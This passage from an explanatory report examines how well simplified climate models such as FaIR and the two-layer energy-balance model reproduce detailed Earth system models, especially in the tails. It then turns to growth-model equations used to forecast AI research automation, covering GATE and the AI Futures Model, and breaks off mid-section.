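Sometimes the detailed model takes too much computation to run even once, or nobody has built it. The analyst then can't count misses and false alarms, but can still test the reduced model on special cases with known solutions. The analyst may also be able to add a missing mechanism in a crude form and vary its strength over a plausible range. If the tail probability hardly changes, a more detailed version of that mechanism would probably matter little.

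Leaving out a mechanism that can push the output only one way gives a one-sided bound. For example, debris under a bridge can only raise the water level upstream. A formula that leaves out debris therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of a flood upstream, provided that the rest of the formula and the input distributions are right.

If the analyst can also limit the size of the missing effect, moving the threshold gives bounds on both sides. Let t be the threshold and b the largest possible difference between the two models' outputs for the same input. Then

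P(reduced output > t + b) ≤ P(detailed output > t) ≤ P(reduced output > t − b)

If the reduced output has a standard normal distribution, t is 3 and b is 0.5, the detailed model's tail probability is between 0.00023 and 0.0062. The upper end is 27 times the lower, but the range may still be narrow enough for a decision. For example, if the owner of a dyke can accept a risk of 1 in 100, the dyke is good enough anywhere in that range.

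The value of b is usually a judgement, and doubt about it adds to the upper bound. If the analyst is only 99 percent sure that the difference never exceeds 0.5, the upper bound rises from 0.0062 to about 0.016, because there is a 1 percent chance that the limit is wrong, and the detailed output could then be extreme for every input. Running the reduced model more times can't reduce that chance. The analyst would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure of the limit to defend a tail probability of 1 in 1,000 this way.

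## What has climate science found by testing simple models against detailed ones?

Simple climate models can usually match the average global warming in a detailed model to within a few tenths of a degree. They disagree more about the upper end of the range, and some give the right warming only because two errors cancel.

The detailed models are Earth system models, which simulate how energy, moisture and chemicals move through the atmosphere, oceans and land. One run takes weeks to months on a supercomputer. A simple climate model typically tracks only yearly global averages and simulates 350 years in a fraction of a second. Climate scientists often call these simple models "emulators", but most are mechanistic reduced models.

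### From emissions to warming

FaIR (Finite Amplitude Impulse Response) is a widely used simple climate model that calculates warming from emissions in three steps.

The carbon cycle comes first and turns carbon dioxide emissions into a concentration in the air. FaIR divides the added carbon among a few pools that drain at different speeds. The pools drain more slowly as the planet warms and the land and oceans absorb more carbon, so a tonne emitted late in a high-emission scenario stays in the air longer than a tonne emitted today.

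The model then converts concentrations into radiative forcing, the extra heating in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so a rise from 280 to 420 parts per million adds about 2.2. Other greenhouse gases add to the total, and aerosols (fine particles, many of them from pollution) mostly reduce it.

The last step distributes this heat between two reservoirs. Nayak, Armour and Battisti (2025), in *Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections*, give the equations:

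C · dT/dt = F + λT − εγ(T − T₀)

C₀ · dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

T is the warming of the surface layer (air, land and upper ocean), and T₀ is the warming of the deep ocean. C and C₀ are the heat capacities of the two layers, and F is the forcing. The feedback λ is a negative number that measures how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. The coefficient γ sets how quickly heat passes into the deep ocean. The factor ε allows the feedback to change while the ocean is still taking up heat.

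If the forcing stops changing, the two layers eventually reach the same temperature, and T = −F/λ. With λ at −1.24, doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 3.71/1.24 = 3.0 °C of warming. The eventual warming from a doubling is called the equilibrium climate sensitivity.

### How the IPCC calibrated FaIR

A simple climate model may have up to 100 adjustable parameters, according to Smith in *The role 'emulator' models play in climate change projections*. Modellers tune each component to a different experiment with Earth system models. For example, runs in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples show how quickly the surface and the deep ocean warm. For the carbon cycle, modellers guess how temperature, stored carbon and uptake are related, then fit that relationship to dedicated runs.

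Next, the modeller draws thousands or millions of parameter combinations at random, runs the model with each, and discards the versions that don't reproduce the climate's observed recent history.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used this approach in its Sixth Assessment Report. The panel started from distributions based on its best estimates of the forcing, the climate's response and the carbon cycle, and kept the versions of FaIR that agreed with observed warming, ocean heat uptake and carbon dioxide concentrations. It also wanted the ensemble to match its assessment of climate sensitivity, which it judged very likely to be between 2 and 5 °C.

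Several of the newest Earth system models have a sensitivity outside that range, mostly above it, and some also warm too quickly in the near term. The calibrated ensemble therefore gives less extreme warming than the raw collection of detailed models. The IPCC deliberately let the simple model depart from the detailed ones because observations and other evidence suggested that some of the detailed ones were too sensitive.

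Simple models also covered many more scenarios. Earth system modellers had nine standard emission scenarios to run, while the IPCC had to assess more than 1,000 for its Fifth Assessment Report. For the Sixth, the IPCC tested four simple models and judged three suitable for the working group that assesses ways of cutting emissions. It also used simple models to attribute past warming to different gases and to extend projections beyond 2100. Smith warns that simple models can't replace Earth system models for studying changes in weather extremes.

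### The intercomparison project

In its earlier report on 1.5 °C of warming, the IPCC had called the accuracy of simple climate models a "substantial knowledge gap". Modellers responded with the Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project, in which many teams ran their models on the same inputs.

*Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 1* (Nicholls, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2020) compared 15 models across 19 experiments, including the historical period, future scenarios and idealised tests. The simplest models calculated only global temperature from forcing, while the most complex, MAGICC, tracked 43 greenhouse gases and had 50 ocean layers in each hemisphere. All the models reproduced the roughly 1 °C of warming since pre-industrial times. When teams tuned their models to particular Earth system models, the root-mean-square error in global temperature was within 0.2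 °C over a range of experiments.

An error of 0.2 °C, averaged over many years and experiments, is a good result for average behaviour. But it is also two-fifths of the difference between the 1.5 °C and 2 °C targets, and the average doesn't show how the error changes in the most extreme cases.

The second phase tested whole probability distributions. Nicholls, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2*, compared nine models with ten benchmarks, such as climate sensitivity and past warming. Each benchmark was a range taken from other research. They measured how far each model's low, central and high values were from the benchmark's. The table gives the median gap across the models for seven of the ten benchmarks.

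| Benchmark | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming from 1961–1990 to 2000–2019 | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity | 16% | 12% | 20% |
| Warming at the time of doubling, if carbon dioxide rises 1% a year | 38% | 7% | 7% |
| Warming per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Heat gained by the oceans, 1971–2018 | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Forcing from methane | 4% | 6% | 18% |
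| Forcing from aerosols | 14% | 10% | 19% |

The low and high ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles in the first four rows, and the 17th and 83rd in the rest. The models generally matched the middle better than the ends, with exceptions such as the third row, where they matched the high end and the middle equally well.

A 20 percent error in a percentile can mean a much larger error in a tail probability. The benchmark for climate sensitivity has an 83rd percentile of 3.9 °C and a 95th percentile of 4.7 °C. A model whose 95th percentile is 20 percent too low gives a 5 percent chance of a sensitivity above 3.76 °C. The benchmark gives more than 17 percent, so the model understates that risk by a factor of more than three.

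Some of the disagreement may come from the benchmarks. Nicholls and colleagues took them from separate studies, so a consistent model may be unable to match them all. For example, their figure for warming at the time CO2 doubles looks low compared with their figure for climate sensitivity. The two models calibrated to these same benchmarks, MAGICC and MCE, scored well, but that is weaker evidence than success on data the modellers hadn't used.

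The nine models' projections also differed more at the high end. This table shows the differences in degrees of warming since 1995–2014.

| Scenario and period | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Very low emissions, 2081–2100 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| Low emissions, peak warming | 0.65 to 1.1 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Very high emissions, end of century | 2.5 to 3.6 | 3.8 to 5.4 |
| Very high emissions, 2250–2300 | 4.5 to 8.0 | 7.8 to 12.3 |

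In the two low-emission scenarios, the models' estimates differed about three times as much at the 95th percentile as at the median. One reason is that in FaIR and another model called EMGC, many parameter combinations led to continued warming after carbon dioxide emissions reached net zero, which raised the upper end of their estimates.

This affects decisions about climate targets. In the very-low-emission scenario, the models' 95th percentiles for peak warming ranged from about 1.7 to 2.8 °C above pre-industrial levels, including the about 0.8 °C of warming that occurred before 1995–2014. Some models therefore estimated the chance of passing 2 °C at below 5 percent and others at above 5 percent.

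Calibration narrowed the disagreement between models. The three that best matched past warming agreed to within about 0.1 °C in the low-emission scenarios, in both their best estimates and their ranges. But when some teams recalibrated to a newer temperature record that shows more past warming, their projections became noticeably warmer. Close agreement between models calibrated to the same data can therefore coexist with errors they all take from that data.

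The models' structure also affected their results. Two of the nine models, OSCAR and SCM4OPT, let climate change affect the cooling from aerosols. By the end of the century, this made their aerosol forcing 0.3 to 0.8 watts per square metre more negative than the other models'. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that models without this feedback may understate the spread of future temperatures.

### The right past and the wrong future

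Matching the observed past was central to the IPCC's calibration, but nobody can yet check whether a model that matches the past also projects the future correctly. Nayak and colleagues tested this by using detailed models as substitutes for the real world. They calibrated the two-layer model to the past portion of each simulation from four detailed models, then compared its projections with the rest of that simulation, up to 2100.

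For each detailed simulation, one study sampled 1,000 versions of the two-layer model and gave each one exactly the same forcing as the detailed model. It kept only the versions that matched the detailed model's surface warming and ocean heat uptake over 2000–2020, allowing for natural variation.

In three of the four cases, the calibrated ensemble's average projection was close to the detailed model's warming under a medium-emission scenario. The exception was a French model, IPSL-CM6A-LR, which warmed by 3.58 °C by 2080–2100, compared with the ensemble's average of 3.18 °C.

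Individual versions did much worse than the average. By the end of the century, only 36 percent of the calibrated versions were within the spread of the Japanese model MIROC6, and 12 percent were within the spread of the British model HadGEM3. Even a perfect record of past warming, heat uptake and forcing would therefore leave a wide range of possible futures.

The two equations show why. Early on, the deep ocean has hardly warmed, so T₀ is close to zero, and the surface layer adjusts quickly. The first equation then becomes approximately

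T = F / (εγ − λ)

and the heat passing into the ocean is about γT. Observations of both quantities determine γ and the sum εγ − λ, but they don't determine λ on its own. The two versions below have the same γ (0.7) and the same sum (2.0).

| Version | ε | λ | Warming at a forcing of 2.8 | Ocean heat uptake | Eventual warming from a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.30 | 1.4 °C | 0.98 | 2.9 °C |
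| B | 1.4 | −1.02 | 1.4 °C | 0.98 | 3.6 °C |

Versions A and B fit the past equally well and differ only as the deep ocean warms. A wide ensemble is the right response to this ambiguity, because a modeller who kept only version A would have a precise projection and no sign that version B was possible.

A wide ensemble doesn't correct a missing mechanism, however. In all four detailed models, the feedback weakened over time, partly because the pattern of sea-surface warming changed. In the two-layer model, the feedback stayed nearly constant, since ε can change it only as the deep ocean warms relative to the surface. This caused little error for MIROC6, where most of the weakening happened before 2000. In the French model, the feedback kept weakening during this century, and the two-layer model projected too little warming.

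The two-layer model matched HadGEM3's average warming because errors in its feedback and its ocean heat uptake cancelled. When Nayak and colleagues replaced only the feedback with HadGEM3's own value, the projected warming fell by 0.19 °C. Replacing only the ocean heat uptake raised it by 0.14 °C. Errors that cancel in a medium-emission scenario may not cancel in an extreme one.

For each detailed model, they also calibrated the two-layer model to the simulation with the most strongly negative past feedback, meaning that the Earth was shedding unusually large amounts of heat. The two-layer model then substantially underestimated future warming in all four cases. The real climate may have been in a similar state recently. If so, and if the feedback weakens later, projections calibrated to observations would be too low.

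Nayak and colleagues recommend that modellers routinely run this kind of test before using a simple model for projections. The test should use realistic forcing, because calibrating only to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide led to overestimates of warming in three of the four cases. It should also check the feedback and the heat uptake separately, because checking only temperature would have missed the problem with HadGEM3. Four detailed models are a small sample, and the test covers only FaIR's temperature equations, not its carbon cycle.

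Cancelling errors also occur outside temperature models. *Causal Fingerprints Reveal Hidden Mechanisms in Partially-Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents simplified models that reproduce the same summary statistics as a fuller model, although one of them lacks a feedback and another has almost no hidden noise. Those statistics alone therefore cannot show which mechanism is at work.

Varying the inputs is a better test of a mechanism. In *Towards the validation of a traceable climate model hierarchies*, Tokmakian and Challenor (2017) run a simple model and a complex model over a broad range of matching inputs. They fit one statistical function to the simple model's response and another to the difference between the two models' responses. If the sum of the two functions predicts the complex model's response well, the simple model's mechanism may be operating in the complex model too.

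A test of this approach on heat flow varied the starting temperature and the rate at which heat spreads. With the correct simple model, 99 of 100 new cases fell within the expected error. With a wrong model, which had a fixed rate of spreading and starting temperatures of the opposite sign, 32 of 100 differences fell outside the expected error, and the R-squared of the combined prediction was only 0.36.

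A weakness of the method is that the flexible function fitted to the difference could make up for a wrong mechanism that depends on the right inputs. In the failed trial, it couldn't do so because the rate of spreading wasn't among its inputs. An analyst should therefore also check how much of the complex model's variation the simple model explains without the correction.

### Memory, hidden variables, noise and nonlinearity

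Planners need more than global temperature, so many use another simple model to estimate local climate. The most common method is pattern scaling, which multiplies global warming by a fixed number for each place. Womack, Flierl and colleagues (2026) analyse this method and five others in *A theoretical framework to understand sources of error in Earth System Model emulation*. Their definition of an emulator excludes models such as FaIR, but the same sources of error can affect any reduced model.

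In a general equation for climate, a variable changes because of its own dynamics, an external forcing and random noise. An emulator of this system can go wrong in four ways. It may leave out the effect of past forcing on the present (memory). It may leave out a hidden variable, such as aerosol pollution over India. It may fit noise as if it were a real trend. Or it may treat the response as proportional to the forcing when it isn't, as in the Arctic, where melting ice exposes darker water that absorbs more heat.

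Memory is the easiest of these to see in numbers. In one of their small models, the land has the heat capacity of 5 metres of water, and the high-latitude ocean has that of 1,500 metres. The feedbacks are −0.86 and −0.67. If no heat flowed between the two and the forcing grew exponentially with a time constant of 50 years, each would warm in proportion to

1 / (C/50 − λ)

with C in watt-years per square metre per degree. The land would warm about five times as much as the ocean. After the forcing levelled off, the ocean would slowly catch up, and both would approach −F/λ, which is about 28 percent higher for the ocean. An analyst who had fitted the pattern during the period of growth would keep predicting five times as much warming on land. Heat exchange between the regions reduces this contrast, but Womack and colleagues prove that the error doesn't vanish, even at equilibrium.

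They tested the six methods on toy models, each designed to expose one or two of the problems.

| Problem | Toy model | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Land and two ocean regions | Pattern scaling had the largest errors in every pairing of training and test scenarios |
| Hidden variable | Atmosphere above an ocean, with the ocean's temperature withheld | Errors of a method that had done well on the first model rose by several orders of magnitude in some cases |
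| Noise | Land and two ocean regions, with random variation | One method gave useless results unless the analyst smoothed the fit |
| Nonlinearity and chaos | A modified version of Lorenz's weather equations | A response estimated from 5,000 runs was still far from one estimated from 50,000 |

The most accurate methods overall used response functions. A response function describes how temperature changes over the years after a single pulse of forcing, and the emulator adds up the effects of all past pulses. On the first toy model, response functions measured from pairs of runs, one with a small perturbation and one without, had errors of about 0.5 to 1.3 percent.

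The choice of training scenario also mattered. When forcing grows exponentially, every part of the model soon grows at the same rate, so it is hard to tell from the data which parts respond quickly and which slowly. A sudden jump in forcing reveals the difference. In a later essay, *Advancing more efficient, accurate and reliable climate emulators* (2026), Womack argues that the standard emission scenarios are not necessarily the best ones for training an emulator.

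These toy-model tests measured errors in average climate, not in extremes. A reduced model also needs the right spread, which depends on how it represents the variables it leaves out. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2025) reduces a system of three interacting variables to one. Leaving out the other two makes the remaining variable's future depend on its past as well as its present. The reduced model produced the wrong distribution when it used constant-size noise. It reproduced the distribution, and most of the change in variance after a disturbance, when the size of the noise depended on the system's state and the data were averaged over longer periods.

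A test in unfamiliar conditions can expose errors that ordinary tests miss. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response of Ocean Climate Emulators* (2026) tested ocean emulators under the conditions of a past climate. The emulators captured some of the pattern of change, but their response was too weak, at only about a third of the correct size in the Indian Ocean. An emulator with that fault would understate extreme changes even if it put them in the right places.

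Analysts can also pass errors from one simple model to the next when they chain them together. In *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025), FaIR estimates global temperature from emissions, and pattern scaling then provides the input for a model of local climate. According to the paper, this approach neglects memory and any forcing that global temperature doesn't capture. Both errors would remain even if FaIR were perfect.

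### Ice cliffs and carbon prices

Simplifying a single mechanism can change a projection by more than all the parameter uncertainty in the rest of the model. Sea-level rise from Antarctica is the best-known case. Floating ice shelves hold back much of the ice on land. If the shelves broke up, they could leave ice cliffs too tall to support their own weight. Each collapse might expose another tall cliff, and the ice would retreat faster and faster.

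DeConto and Pollard added a simple version of this process to an ice-sheet model in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (2016). In the resulting projections, Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions stayed high, far more than in most earlier models.

Edwards and colleagues re-examined that work in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability* (2019). They used a statistical emulator of the ice-sheet model to compare projections with and without cliff collapse, in effect an ablation test. With cliff collapse included, the most likely contribution to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions was 45 centimetres. Removing it lowered the 95th percentile to below 43 centimetres, so a contribution of 45 centimetres or more had less than a 5 percent chance.

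Past data were not enough to distinguish between the two. Edwards and colleagues found that the model could reproduce ancient sea levels and recent ice loss without any cliff collapse. That doesn't show that cliff collapse is impossible, because the conditions that trigger it may not have occurred in the periods with good data.

Later work has made a rapid collapse this century look less likely, at least for Thwaites Glacier. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century* (2024), Morlighem and colleagues put a more physically detailed rule for cliff failure into three ice-sheet models. The simulated glacier did not go into runaway retreat before 2100, even if its ice shelf collapsed now. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report had left ice cliff instability out of its main projections but said that a total sea-level rise approaching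 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

A second case comes from the economic models used to recommend a price on carbon dioxide emissions, which need a climate module fast enough to run thousands of times. In *Are Economists Getting Climate Dynamics Right and Does It Matter?* (2021), Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues compared such modules with Earth system models. They found that most of the economic models had far too long a delay between emissions and warming, and that few accounted for the land and oceans absorbing a smaller share of emissions as they warm and fill with carbon.

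Both faults made the recommended carbon price too low. The delay lowers the price because economists discount future damage. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 100 dollars of damage is worth 74 dollars today if it occurs ten years after the emission, but only 23 dollars if it occurs after fifty years. The delay also exaggerates the importance of the discount rate. Cutting the rate from 3 to 1 percent raises the value of the ten-year damage by about a fifth, to 91 dollars, but more than doubles the value of the fifty-year damage, to 61 dollars.

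Leaving out the carbon feedback matters most in high-emission scenarios, because the feedback grows with warming and stored carbon. A module without it could match Earth system models at low emissions and still give too little warming in the worst cases. FaIR includes the feedback and is still fast enough to use in an economic model.

### When the detailed model is too slow to sample

Despite these failures, *Why Simpler Computer Simulation Models Can Be Epistemically Better for Informing Decisions* (Helgeson, Srikrishnan, Keller and Tuana, 2020) argues that analysts should not always prefer the more detailed model. According to *Simpler models may be better for determining some climate risk* (Messer, 2020), the paper describes a trade-off between how realistically a model can represent a system and how well it can show the uncertainty in its own predictions. A model too slow to run many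 times can't usefully estimate the probability of rare events such as floods, however realistic it is.

The size of the advantage depends on how wrong the simple model is. Suppose that an extreme outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the detailed model, which an analyst takes as correct. A reduced model runs a million times, so its sampling error is negligible, but it has a structural error. If P is the true probability, N detailed runs become more accurate when their standard error, √(P(1−P)/N), is smaller than the reduced model's error, which happens when

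N > P(1−P) / (P(reduced) − P)²

| Reduced model's estimate | Error | Detailed runs needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 10 percent too low | 100,000 |
| 0.0005 | Half the true value | 4,000 |
| 0.002 | Twice the true value | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | Ten times the true value | 13 |

A reduced model that is wrong by a factor of two is therefore more accurate than hundreds of detailed runs. Even hundreds would be a lot in climate science. Of the four detailed models that Nayak and colleagues used, the one with the most simulations had 50. If none of 50 random runs is extreme, the true probability could still be as high as about 6 percent. Those 50 simulations also differ only by natural variation, so they don't show how the results would change with different model parameters.

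This comparison overstates the value of reduced models in one respect. A reduced model that gave the extreme outcome a probability of zero would count as equal to 1,000 detailed runs, even though it had missed the risk. The analyst can also calculate the sampling error of the detailed runs from the runs themselves, but can't calculate the reduced model's structural error from its own output.

Helgeson and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when the extremes come from unusual values of parameters that the simple model contains, such as a very high climate sensitivity, which FaIR can sample as often as an analyst likes. It is weakest when they come from a mechanism that the simple model lacks. For example, more runs of an ice-sheet model without cliff collapse would only make the lower projection more precise.

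An analyst who isn't sure whether a mechanism is real can run the model with and without it, then weight the results by how likely the mechanism is. Suppose the chance of more than 43 centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica is 5 percent without cliff collapse and 50 percent with it. The overall probability is 14 percent if the analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that cliffs behave this way, and 23 percent if the analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance. More evidence about how ice breaks would narrow the range between these estimates, and slow, detailed models are most useful for providing it. Womack similarly proposes running the standard climate scenarios on emulators and using the computing time this frees to study tipping points with full-scale models.

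## What do growth models of AI development contain?

A growth model of AI development is a set of equations for how fast AI improves as AI systems take over more of the research. Economists devised the basic equations to study research in general, and AI forecasters adapted them to estimate when AI will be able to do most AI research and how likely progress is to become very fast after that.

Growth models of AI development differ in scope and detail. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, covers AI and the whole world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the AI Futures Model, which concentrates on research inside a leading AI company. In 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published Thomas Kwa's note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which cuts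 the AI Futures Model down to eight parameters.

Climate scientists can compare an Earth system model with decades of measured temperatures. None of these growth models of AI development has passed a comparable test, so calling one "more detailed" means only that it contains more mechanisms.

### Effective compute and the automation fraction

Growth models usually reduce the state of AI to one number, effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a company triples its chips and finds training methods that need half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

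*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures software efficiency by how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year. For advanced models, the estimates the paper collects range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process.

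Because effective compute is a single number, it doesn't distinguish algorithms that reduce the computation needed for existing abilities from those that make new abilities possible. *GATE* lists this among its limitations. The AI Futures Project, which built the AI Futures Model, points out that nobody can calculate effective compute without first choosing a test of capability, because software efficiency is measured by the computation needed to reach the same score.

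The automation fraction, f, is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Each model has a curve that gives f for any level of effective compute. In GATE, f is the share of all labour tasks in the economy, not just research tasks.

### The growth equation

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software, a common form of it is

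growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows down, because S^(−β) shrinks as S grows. Steady progress requires ever more research. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as S^β, which means that

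growth rate of S = (λ/β) · growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. The equation becomes

growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

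The sign of the exponent λ − β determines how growth behaves. If it is negative (r below 1), growth slows as the software improves. If it is zero, growth is exponential. If it is positive (r above 1), each improvement speeds up the next, producing a software intelligence explosion. The equation's solution then reaches infinity in a finite time, which a real system can't do, so some limit missing from the equation must stop the growth.

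Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to research, r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years | 164 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
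| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

A small difference in r therefore matters much more for extreme outcomes than for moderate ones. Changing r from 0.8 to 1.25 changes the time for a 1,000-fold improvement by a factor of about 4, and the time for a million-fold improvement by a factor of about 23.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ and β also affect how sharply. GATE uses λ = 0.4 for human researchers, mainly from data on the chess program Stockfish, and β = 0.32. These values again give an r of 1.25, but a million-fold improvement would take 12 years instead of 7.

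Forecasters can estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort has tripled every year, r is 0.83 with software efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, 1 with 3-fold growth, and 2.1 with 10-fold growth. The published estimates of software progress are therefore too far apart to show whether r is above or below 1.

The condition r > 1 also assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that covers partial automation as well. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates on its own if the product of three numbers is above 1:

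- the returns to research
- the elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities
- the elasticity of AI capabilities to software efficiency

For example, if r is 1.25, a 1 percent rise in capabilities adds only half a percent to research effort, and the last elasticity is 1 or less, then the product is at most 0.625. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI development was below the threshold in 2026 but moving towards it.

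### The bottleneck rule

While people still have to do some of the research, their tasks can slow the rest. How much they slow it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, a scarce task limits total research output. If σ is zero, tasks can't replace one another at all, as when every experiment needs both a program and a person to approve it.

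A standard formula for combining tasks is

R = [f · a^ρ + (1 − f) · h^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the amount of work on each automated task and h is the amount on each task that people still do. The largest possible speed-up follows in four steps:

1. Before automation, N researchers spread their time evenly over all tasks, so f = 0, h = N and R = N.
2. If automated tasks cost nothing, AI can do an unlimited amount of them. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a^ρ shrinks to zero and R = (1 − f)^(1/ρ) · h.
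3. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of these gets more attention: h = N/(1 − f).
4. Substituting this and dividing by N gives the maximum speed-up, (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

When σ is zero, the rule becomes 1/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

| Share automated, f | σ = 0 (Kwa's model) | σ = 0.33 (coding in the AI Futures Model) | σ = 0.61 (the economy in GATE) |
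|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 350 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 120,000 |

The choice of σ matters much more near full automation than early on. At 50 percent automation the highest and lowest speed-ups differ by a factor of 3, and at 99 percent by a factor of about 1,200. Automating the last few tasks also increases the speed-up more than automating the first few. Under Amdahl's law, going from 98 to 99 percent automation doubles the maximum speed-up, just as going from zero to 50 percent does.

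The rule assumes that people can change tasks. If they can't, h stays at N and the maximum falls to (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)). One of GATE's examples has a σ of 2/3 and unlimited labour for a third of all tasks. Output then rises 2.25-fold if no workers change tasks, compared with 3.4-fold under the first formula, where displaced workers move to the other tasks. If σ is zero and workers can't move, automating 99 percent of tasks would not raise output.

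Progress speeds up by less than research labour does. With λ = 0.4, ten times the research effort makes software improve only 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If AI provides unlimited labour but chips for experiments stay scarce, the supply of chips limits progress.

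The bottleneck rule also limits the growth equation. If f stops at, say, 90 percent, the speed-up from automation has a fixed maximum, and S^(−β) then slows progress again. On fixed hardware, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires f to keep rising towards 1, or some other quality of the AI's research to keep improving.

### GATE

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) contains the most mechanisms of the three models. Its three modules form a loop. Investment produces effective compute, effective compute automates work, and automation raises economic output, some of which goes back into AI.

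The AI development module turns money into effective compute in three ways: buying chips, paying for hardware research and paying for software research. Better software improves every existing chip at once, while better hardware affects only new ones. Both kinds of research follow the growth equation, with spending in place of research effort.

Several frictions slow this module down:

- **The cost of rapid expansion.** Chip factories take years to build, so the price rises steeply with the speed of growth. At the default settings, adding chips at a rate of 50 percent of the existing stock per year costs 3.75 times as much per chip as adding them very slowly. At 100 percent a year, it costs ten times as much.
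- **Wear and obsolescence.** About 30 percent of the computing stock disappears each year.
- **Technical ceilings.** Progress in hardware and software slows as each approaches a maximum. The default maximum for software is 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency in the table of parameters, although the accompanying text gives 100,000. With a maximum of 10,000, software that had improved 100-fold would progress at half the rate it would have without a ceiling.
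- **Heat.** The Earth can absorb only so much waste heat from computers, which limits total computation to about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year.

The automation module starts from the largest training run. In GATE, AI systems can compensate for a smaller training run by using more computation per task. By default, using 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as making the training run ten times as large.

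The automation fraction stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches a starting point, then rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold, until AI can do every task. The distance between the starting point and full automation is the "FLOP gap", named after floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A narrower gap makes automation more sudden. If automation starts to spread at 10³² operations and is complete at 10³⁶, then at 10³⁴ AI can do half of the tasks it couldn't do at the start.

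Once AI can do a task, the number of "digital workers" on it is the computing power assigned to the task divided by the computing power one worker needs. GATE assumes by default that the hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power per worker as the easiest.

The economic module combines human and digital labour with physical capital to produce the world's output. An imaginary planner divides this output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximise people's consumption over time, with less weight on the distant future. Users can choose whether displaced workers move freely to other tasks or never work again. They can also make the planner undervalue research, or make it unsure whether full automation is possible.

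The planner in GATE invests far more than real companies do. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of the world's output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was worth $500 billion. GATE therefore describes what a perfectly coordinated world might do, rather than what competing companies with limited funds will do.

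GATE also leaves out training data, new kinds of work for people and technical progress outside AI. For estimating very fast progress, its most important omission is AI researchers. Software progress in the model depends on spending, regardless of who or what does the research, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer and further investment more worthwhile. The default exponent on spending is 0.14, because GATE assumes that research labour grows less than proportionally with spending. Doubling the budget for software research therefore speeds up progress by 10 percent. The returns to research are 0.44 (0.14/0.32) when measured per dollar, compared with 1.25 per unit of human effort.

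Epoch AI says that GATE's predictions are not its own forecasts. According to the *Epoch impact report 2025*, Epoch AI still has to calibrate the model with real-world data so that it gives realistic predictions.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, by METR's count, and describes AI research in much more detail than GATE. It separates coding from "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its main loop has five steps:

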